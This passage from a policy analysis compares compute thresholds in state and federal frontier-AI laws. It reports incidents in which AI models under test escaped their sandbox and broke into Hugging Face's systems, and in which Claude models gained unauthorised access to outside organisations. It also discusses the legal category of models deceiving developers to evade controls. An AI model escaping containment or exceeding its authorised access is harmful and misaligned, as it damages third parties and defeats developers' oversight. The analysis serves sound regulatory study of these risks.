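| Report critical safety incidents to the state | yes | yes |
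| Publish and follow a safety framework | no | yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | no | yes, normally every three months |

Higher revenue adds to a company's duties but cannot bring a model under the law. A company with $10 billion in revenue has none of these duties if its largest model took 9×10^25 FLOP to train. If it also trains one model above the 10^26 threshold, it has to publish reports and notify the state about incidents for that model only.

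*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, says the law aims to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. Under such a law, covering a model needlessly imposes fairly little burden, especially on a smaller developer, but missing one defeats the purpose because the state gets no evidence about it.

Legislators acknowledge in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law, but they do not discuss models that reach the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP. Governor Gavin Newsom's objection to the scope of an earlier bill, SB 1047, also applies to SB 53. He vetoed SB 1047 partly because covering only the most expensive and large-scale models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models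 Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

### Changing the line, and copying it

California's compute threshold is harder to change than the EU's, which the Commission can change itself. A September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly describes late amendments that removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. The state's Department of Technology now reviews the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

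The review is meant to ensure that the term "frontier model" keeps referring to models at the frontier. The California Department of Technology says it must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, public input, how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute gives an earlier and simpler test than benchmarks do. But if efficient models reach the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold will miss them and fail at the review's main purpose. The department accepted public input until 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's disclosure.

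New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by a Washington think tank, describes all three as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, and Illinois SB 315 also use the 10^26 threshold, so an efficient model that falls below it in California falls below it in all three states.

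New York's original law also had a clause on models distilled from frontier models, but the amendment dropped that clause. Without it, New York has the same gap as California for small models that learn from much larger ones.

### Why the incident was not reportable

The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, summarises the incident. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models when they left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. KQED identifies one as GPT-5.6 Sol and the other as a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face discovered and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

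SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident only if it involves one of the developer's frontier models and qualifies as a "critical safety incident". The developer then has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The duty does not depend on whether a model has been released, and the state's reporting form must include a question about internal use. OpenAI was therefore not exempt just because one model was unreleased.

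The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | How it applies to the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or their alteration or theft, causing death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without human oversight can qualify, but only if the harm is on a very large scale |
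| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Unclear, because the models evaded controls but may not have deceived OpenAI |

For the second kind, the law requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The Hugging Face case fits two of these descriptions, because it was an autonomous cyberattack and the models had evaded OpenAI's control, but the harm was too small for it to be reportable.

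KQED gives another reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law excludes evaluations only from the fourth kind of incident, and only if they are designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking ability. The fourth kind is also the only one that does not require actual harm, so anyone arguing that OpenAI had a duty to report would probably start there. They would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI as well as escaping its controls, and that this demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

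None of this depends on how much compute the models took to train. OpenAI has not published totals, so one or both may have fallen below 10^26 FLOP, in which case the law would have excluded them for a second reason. But even if both had taken 10^27 FLOP, the incident would still have fallen outside the first three kinds, and the argument about the fourth would be the same.

Several accounts make the two conditions easy to confuse. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's view that the incident did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold", which a reader could mistake for the compute threshold. The Assembly's background paper summarizes the compute threshold, the revenue test and the harm conditions together, which suggests that only developers with over $500 million in revenue have to report incidents, but the law has no revenue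 test for this duty. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's disclosure, goes further and says that reliance on the compute threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

Changing each condition separately shows which one matters here.

| Compute threshold | Reportable incidents | Would OpenAI have had to report? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | SB 53's definition | No, on the state's reading |
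| 10^25 FLOP | SB 53's definition | No, for the same reason |
| 10^26 FLOP | Any loss of control | Yes, if a model involved took more than 10^26 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Any loss of control | Yes, if a model involved took more than 10^25 |

Lowering the threshold would have mattered only if legislators had also dropped the requirement for death or injury. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments added the words "death or bodily injury" to the provisions on loss of control and on access to a model's parameters. Under the earlier wording, loss of control of a frontier model was enough, so OpenAI's duty to report would have depended on whether either model's training total was above the threshold.

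### The state's response

The incident led California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to sue OpenAI in November 2026, even though there was no duty to report it. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's argument that poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable". Such a lawsuit comes after the harm and depends on somebody discovering it. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and chose to publish what it knew, but a less alert victim might not have.

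Other incidents came to light only because a developer looked for them. According to the Assembly's background paper, Anthropic reviewed its past tests after OpenAI's announcement and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. KQED points out that other developers may have had such incidents even though they have not reported any. A reporting duty with a lower standard of harm would produce better evidence of such incidents than any compute threshold.

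OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed before the law passed, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its recommendations in three groups:

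- baseline standards set by the state for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment
- wider incident reporting, verified plans for containing and shutting down models, and a state power to order a shutdown in an emergency
- a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

Wider incident reporting addresses the reason SB 53 did not apply. None of the three headline recommendations is a new compute threshold, although standards for "all AI companies" would presumably cover some developers whose models fall below 10^26 FLOP. Testing during training would give the state evidence about a model's abilities before release, which neither a FLOP count nor an incident report can provide.

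These are still proposals. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Frontier Claude models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. They included models that had "pushed the frontier of capabilities". According to IT之家, McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms and said that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute.

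If the disclosure is accurate, SB 53 has missed models it was meant to cover. The Legislature wanted to track the frontier, and the yearly review is supposed to ensure that the definition includes frontier models. A Claude model that advanced the frontier with 8×10^25 FLOP is not legally a frontier model. SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a report on it or to notify the state if it causes a critical safety incident, even if another Claude model makes Anthropic a large frontier developer. The law only encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold.

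This is stronger evidence than DeepSeek-V3 provided. V3 was one model from a developer with limited access to chips, so a regulator might have treated it as an exception. Anthropic has ample compute. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At DeepSeek's cost per FLOP for V3, that would pay for about 50 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, at about $200 million each. The spending covers much more than final training runs, but it shows that a developer can be among the largest buyers of compute and still release frontier models below the threshold.

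Anthropic's interests do not clearly explain the disclosure. A company benefits from a reputation for efficient training, and McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though Anthropic cannot check this without their data. But Anthropic has supported a lower threshold since June, and McCandlish expects that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish accepts that publishing them has a downside.

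McCandlish's statement about "most" models does not show what share of frontier models the threshold covers. Suppose a developer releases ten models in a year, six of them below 10^26 FLOP. If two of those six and all four larger models are at the frontier, the threshold covers four of the six frontier models. If all six smaller models but only one larger model are at the frontier, it covers one of seven. The statement is consistent with either case. It could also be true if the most capable Claude model was well above the threshold.

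Outsiders have tried to guess which models exceeded 10^26 FLOP. In the replies to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, were below that line, while the more capable Mythos and Fable models were above it. Nesov had earlier guessed about 3×10^26 for the Opus 4 series. If the new guess is right, the old one was more than three times the true figure.

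Part of the error may come from numerical precision. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic trained the models with 8-bit numbers, which chips process at least twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but now thinks it probably used 16-bit numbers. SB 53 counts an operation the same way at either precision, so an outsider who knows exactly how many chips a developer used, and for how long, can still be wrong about the total number of operations by a factor of two, or more than four on some newer chips.

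### What private totals leave open

It is also unclear exactly what McCandlish counted. backslashN reports a later clarification that the totals include post-training and reinforcement learning, so omitting those does not explain the low figures. But McCandlish has not published the full method, and the totals depend on whether each multiply-add counts as one operation or two.

Distillation could matter more. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may owe some of its ability to training on the outputs of a larger Claude model. If so, its own training compute could be below 10^26 FLOP while the teacher's was above, and the low figure would reflect both better algorithms and the gap that New York's dropped clause addressed. Regulators would respond differently to each cause, because general improvements in training would let other developers reach the frontier with less compute too, while distillation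 would help only those with access to a strong teacher. A rule about teachers might cover most of that second group.

The disclosure also casts doubt on earlier estimates of how well compute predicts capability. Epoch AI's list put Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, above 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic may have then built better models with less compute, which would be a striking reversal, or the estimate for Opus 4 may have been too high, as McCandlish's comment about outsiders suggests. Analysts who infer compute from capability will overestimate the compute used by efficient models, which makes the correlation between the two look stronger than it is. Forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP may be too high for the same reason.

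On the same day, Anthropic published another measure, its pre-training loss over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in response to a similar record from OpenAI. Researchers could estimate how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from better methods if they also had each model's training compute. A falling loss curve and a statement that most models were below 10^26 FLOP are not enough to make that estimate.

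Outsiders know even less about the Hugging Face incident. McCandlish's figures cover only Claude, not OpenAI's models, so the incident cannot be cited either as a case of a dangerous model that fell below the threshold or as a case where the threshold worked.

SB 53 does little to solve this problem. The report that a developer must publish with each frontier model gives the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, but not its training compute. The developer decides whether a model is above the threshold, and outsiders cannot easily check a decision that it is not. This is hard to reconcile with the Department of Technology's instruction to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify.

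The state could ask large developers to report training compute totals for all their leading models, including those below 10^26 FLOP, and to explain briefly how they counted and whether they used a teacher model. These developers already have to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, and California exempts those summaries from its public records law. A similar exemption could keep the training totals from competitors. Before recommending a new threshold, the Department of Technology could compare the totals with test results to estimate how many frontier models each possible threshold would miss.

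## The 2026 dispute over a 10^25 line in US federal law

In 2026, two proposals in Congress would have put a compute threshold into a federal statute. A bipartisan House draft uses California's figure of 10^26 FLOP, while a bill that Anthropic circulated privately starts at 10^25. Both would impose many of the same duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the think tank CSIS, found that the duties they set out for developers, such as publishing a safety plan and assessing risks, are largely similar. They differ much more in which models and harms they cover.

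A threshold matters more in a federal law than in a state one because both proposals would override state laws like SB 53. If a model fell below the federal threshold, no state frontier law would cover it.

### Two bills and the developers they cover

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the House draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's definitions as close to those in the state laws and reports that the draft includes a revenue test and penalties of up to $1 million a day.

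In July, the sponsors introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, which also uses 10^26 FLOP. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the total includes the original training run and any later substantial modification, and a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts such a run. Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) reports that large developers must publish a safety framework and the very largest must also hire licensed outside auditors. The Commerce Department could change the threshold by rule. The legislative tracker LegiScan's record, *US HB9925* (2026), lists the bill's referral to two House committees and no later action by September.

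Anthropic (2026) set out its own conditions in June in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a list of policy proposals. The rules would apply to a developer that meets both of these tests:

- It develops models that require more than 10^25 FLOP of training.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A startup with $40 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt even if it trained a model with 3×10^25 FLOP. A company with $600 million in AI revenue would also be exempt if its largest model took 9×10^24 FLOP. If that company then trained a model with 2×10^25 FLOP, Anthropic's rules would apply to it, but the FRONTIER Act would not.

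Politico published Anthropic's draft bill in October. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represents the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, who called the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. The bill therefore presumably includes the two conditions above, though Cimino added that the draft leaves out some ideas and that Anthropic will revise parts of it.

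### Anthropic's case for the lower threshold

The framework contains only a brief justification for its scope, which is based on Anthropic's current understanding of the training that dangerous models require. McCandlish later disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. This gave the company a much better argument, because some of those models had advanced the frontier.

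The 10^26 figure dates from October 2023, three years before the leak. If algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given capability every 9 months, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would take about 6×10^24 by October 2026. With a halving time of 11 months, the slowest of the central estimates, it would take about 10^25. Anthropic's threshold is then roughly the 2023 threshold adjusted for three years of better methods.

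But that argument depends on the 2023 figure, for which the Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis. The argument also assumes the law is meant to track a fixed level of danger rather than the frontier.

A 10^25 FLOP threshold would still miss some models, such as DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The framework also keeps California's condition that developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Under the state's reading of that language, the Hugging Face incident would probably still not have required a report.

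### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, criticized the draft the day after it leaked. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he argued on 30 November that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so the rules would reach developers of much weaker systems. He also argued that large companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones, which would help the companies already in the lead.

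A figure of 10^27 is plausible for the largest training runs. Epoch AI put Grok-3 at 4.6×10^26 FLOP in February 2025. If the largest run has grown fivefold a year since then, it would have reached about 8×10^27 by the end of November 2026, so Sacks's figure may be too low. This is an extrapolation, and developers have not published the totals that would confirm it.

The figure of 10^27 FLOP is much too high to describe leading models in general. A Claude model that advanced the frontier with 8×10^25 FLOP would have used only eight times Anthropic's threshold. Given the scatter that Mertens and colleagues measured on MMLU-Pro, a model with eight times as much compute as another would still be weaker about 15% of the time, compared with 1% for a hundredfold gap.

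The claim about startups is weak if the bill keeps the framework's second condition, which limits the rules to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as meeting both conditions. The list omits Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer, some of which may also qualify, but it would have to be missing many more companies for the rules to reach most of Silicon Valley now.

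The objection is stronger as a claim about what will eventually happen. If computing keeps getting cheaper at the usual rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP that costs about $20 million now would cost about $5 million in four years, which any company with $500 million in AI revenue could afford. The compute condition would then exclude few such companies, and the law's reach would depend almost entirely on how many software businesses earn that much from AI.

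Some of those businesses would be young. Cursor, whose Composer 2.5 may have taken more than 10^25 FLOP, could come under the rules once its AI revenue passed $500 million. Whether covering Cursor would be a mistake depends on what Composer can do. A company with that much revenue can afford an evaluation, but it might reasonably ask why it should have to pay for one if its model is far from dangerous.

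### Lowering the threshold in an invented example

To see what is at stake, suppose that developers release 200 new models in a year and that ten of them should concern the regulator. All the numbers in this example are invented. A missed model does r times as much damage as a needlessly covered one, so the total cost of a rule's errors is

r × missed models + needlessly covered models

The table compares three rules and gives this total for three values of r.

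| Rule | Models covered | Of concern | Missed | Needlessly covered | Cost, r = 2 | Cost, r = 10 | Cost, r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 304 |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 60 | 9 | 1 | 51 | 53 | 61 | 101 |
| Above 10^25 FLOP, with a revenue condition | 25 | 8 | 2 | 17 | 21 | 37 | 117 |

The higher threshold is the best rule if r is below 3.25, and the lower threshold alone is best if r is above 34. Between those values, it is best to add the revenue condition to the lower threshold, which removes 35 models from the list, only one of them of concern.

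Heavier duties lower r, and so call for a higher threshold, unless the harm they prevent grows as fast as their cost. If a short yearly report costs a developer $200,000 and getting one about a model of concern prevents $8 million of expected harm, r is 40, and the regulator should ask for reports from everyone above 10^25 FLOP. An outside evaluation that costs $10 million and prevents $100 million of harm gives an r of 10, which favors the revenue condition. A licence that delays each release at a cost of $100 million and prevents $250 million of harm gives an r of 2.5, which favors 10^26.

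Sacks and Anthropic could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the threshold, because Sacks emphasizes the 51 needlessly covered models and Anthropic emphasizes the six that 10^26 misses. Anthropic's proposed duties include a risk report every six months, regular attempts to break into the developer's own systems, and an independent evaluator. These duties cost much more than a yearly report but are much less restrictive than a licence, so a developer condition makes sense for them.

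The number of models the regulator can examine also matters. If its staff can examine only 30 a year and choose them at random from the 60 above 10^25 FLOP, they will examine an average of 4.5 of the nine models of concern, barely more than the four they would examine with a threshold of 10^26. With the revenue condition, they could examine all 25 covered models, including eight of concern.

The quality of the audits can matter more than the threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's bill, while the FRONTIER Act would license them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects uncertified auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Suppose a licensed auditor finds the danger in 80% of models of concern and a self-certified one in 30%.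 The 10^26 rule with licensed auditors would then find 3.2 dangerous models a year, while the combined rule with self-certified auditors would find only 2.4, despite covering twice as many models of concern.

A finding is also less useful if the government cannot act on it. To block a model under the leaked bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model poses an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. Cimino defends judicial review as a protection against abuse, but accepts that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

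Finally, someone has to be able to correct the threshold. The framework recommends that an agency review its conditions at least once a year, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department adjust the 10^26 figure. Hashim describes the leaked bill as much more rigid, since only Congress could strengthen the rules. Because methods are improving quickly, an adjustable 10^26 threshold could become stricter than the leaked bill's within a few years.

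### Replacing compute with capability tests

Legislators could also use something other than compute. The table shows the main candidates.

| Criterion | What it measures | When it is known | Cost of measuring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations spent on training | Before training, as an estimate | Very low | Misses efficient and distilled models |
| Capability tests | What a model does under test | During or after training | Low for standard benchmarks, high for dangerous abilities | Testers may fail to bring out an ability |
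| Revenue | The size of the business | After the accounting year | Low, once the law defines AI revenue | Misses a laboratory with little to sell |
| Research spending | Resources for developing AI | Roughly in advance, from budgets | Low, but companies classify spending differently | Misses cheap but capable models |
| Number of users | How widely people use a model | After release | Low | Misses unreleased models |

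The Center for Data Innovation asks Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests advanced models, to develop a capability-based federal definition with the private sector and update it regularly. The definition would cover abilities relevant to the risks the law addresses, such as helping to build a weapon. A single definition would also stop federal, state and European rules from diverging further.

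It argues that developers can derive a strong model from an existing one with little compute, by distillation, pruning (removing parameters) or quantization (storing each parameter with fewer digits). Distillation is a good objection to compute thresholds, but pruning and quantization are weaker ones because they start from the parameters of an already trained model. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run, so a pruned version of a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP should stay above the threshold.

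A model has to be tested to find out whether it meets a capability definition. Transformer argues that if legislators abandoned compute thresholds, they would have to require expensive evaluations of every new model, which would ruin many startups. An evaluation costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. If it cost $1 million, also an invented figure, a company with $10 million in yearly revenue would spend 10% of that revenue on it, while a company with $10 billion would spend 0.01%.

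Testing every model would also be wasteful. In the invented example, testing the 60 models above 10^25 FLOP would cost $60 million and find nine of concern, or about $6.7 million per model found. Testing the other 140 would cost $140 million and find one more. Sacks's worry about small developers therefore supports keeping some compute threshold, even if it also supports a higher one.

Cheaper tests could do the first round of sorting. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the government track capability with a single index built from many benchmarks. Some benchmarks would be private, which makes them harder to game, and outside testers would have access to models that companies use only internally. The proposal is meant for slowing AI development, but the same index could also be used to decide which developers must file reports.

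Using the index in a law, however, would change the incentive to game it. Developers normally want high scores, and private questions stop them from training a model on the answers. A developer that wants to stay below a legal threshold would prefer a low score, which it could get by giving the model poor tools or too little time. Private questions wouldn't prevent this, so the outside testers would have to choose the tools and settings themselves.

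### Regulating the developer

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules for frontier AI should depend mainly on the organisation that develops the models. One possible trigger is a company's total yearly spending on AI research or on compute. Because this total covers all of the company's experiments and training, nobody has to decide which experiments count towards GPT-5 or how much of a teacher model's training counts towards its student. Such a rule also applies before any particular model exists, and to models that the company never releases.

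But a rule based on spending misses a capable model that was trained cheaply, and it covers a company that spends heavily on AI that raises no special concern, such as software for choosing advertisements. When a small outside company distills a large developer's model, the rule covers only the large developer. Transformer claims that spending on a model and its number of users are even less closely related to performance than training compute is, but it gives no figures.

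Rules based on user numbers have the worst timing. A draft statute by Dean Ball sets a threshold of 25 million monthly US users, averaged over the previous twelve months. A new service that gained 40 million US users in its first month and stayed at that level would not reach the threshold until its eighth month. A user threshold may suit consumer protection rules, where harm grows with the number of users, but a single user could be enough for a biological attack.

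A threshold in dollars also drifts, exempting increasingly capable models even if legislators adjust it for inflation. New York's RAISE Act originally applied to models whose training compute cost at least $100 million. At DeepSeek's price, that would buy about 5×10^25 FLOP, and two years later, if computing got cheaper at the usual rate, about 10^26. Better algorithms would meanwhile reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

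### Combining the criteria

Anthropic once proposed a rule based only on the developer's finances. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* puts the cutoffs at about $100 million in yearly revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. The 2026 framework raises the revenue cutoff to $500 million and adds the compute condition, so it leaves out large companies that train only small models.

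Requiring two conditions together always covers fewer models than requiring either one alone, which reduces needless coverage but misses more models. Requiring either of the two has the opposite effect, and an early version of California's SB 1047 took this approach. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, it covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any model that its developer expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second condition allowed for better algorithms. A developer could claim an exemption by explaining in writing why its model could not cause massive harm.

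The idea was sound, but the standard was hard to apply because no model known to exceed 10^26 FLOP came out before 2025. A developer would have had to compare its model with a 2024 model that nobody had publicly released. Named benchmarks and fixed scores would avoid this problem, and the regulator could revise them every year.

Anthropic's framework similarly allows that a capability threshold may make sense once dangerous models need less training. Such a threshold would help most if meeting it were enough to bring a developer of any size under the rules, because the combined conditions miss capable models from small companies. In the invented example, the combined rule misses two models of concern. A benchmark trigger that caught both would lower the weighted error total by 2r and raise it by one for each model it covered needlessly. If r is 10, the trigger would be worth having even if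 it covered 19 models needlessly, as long as it relied on benchmarks that developers already run.
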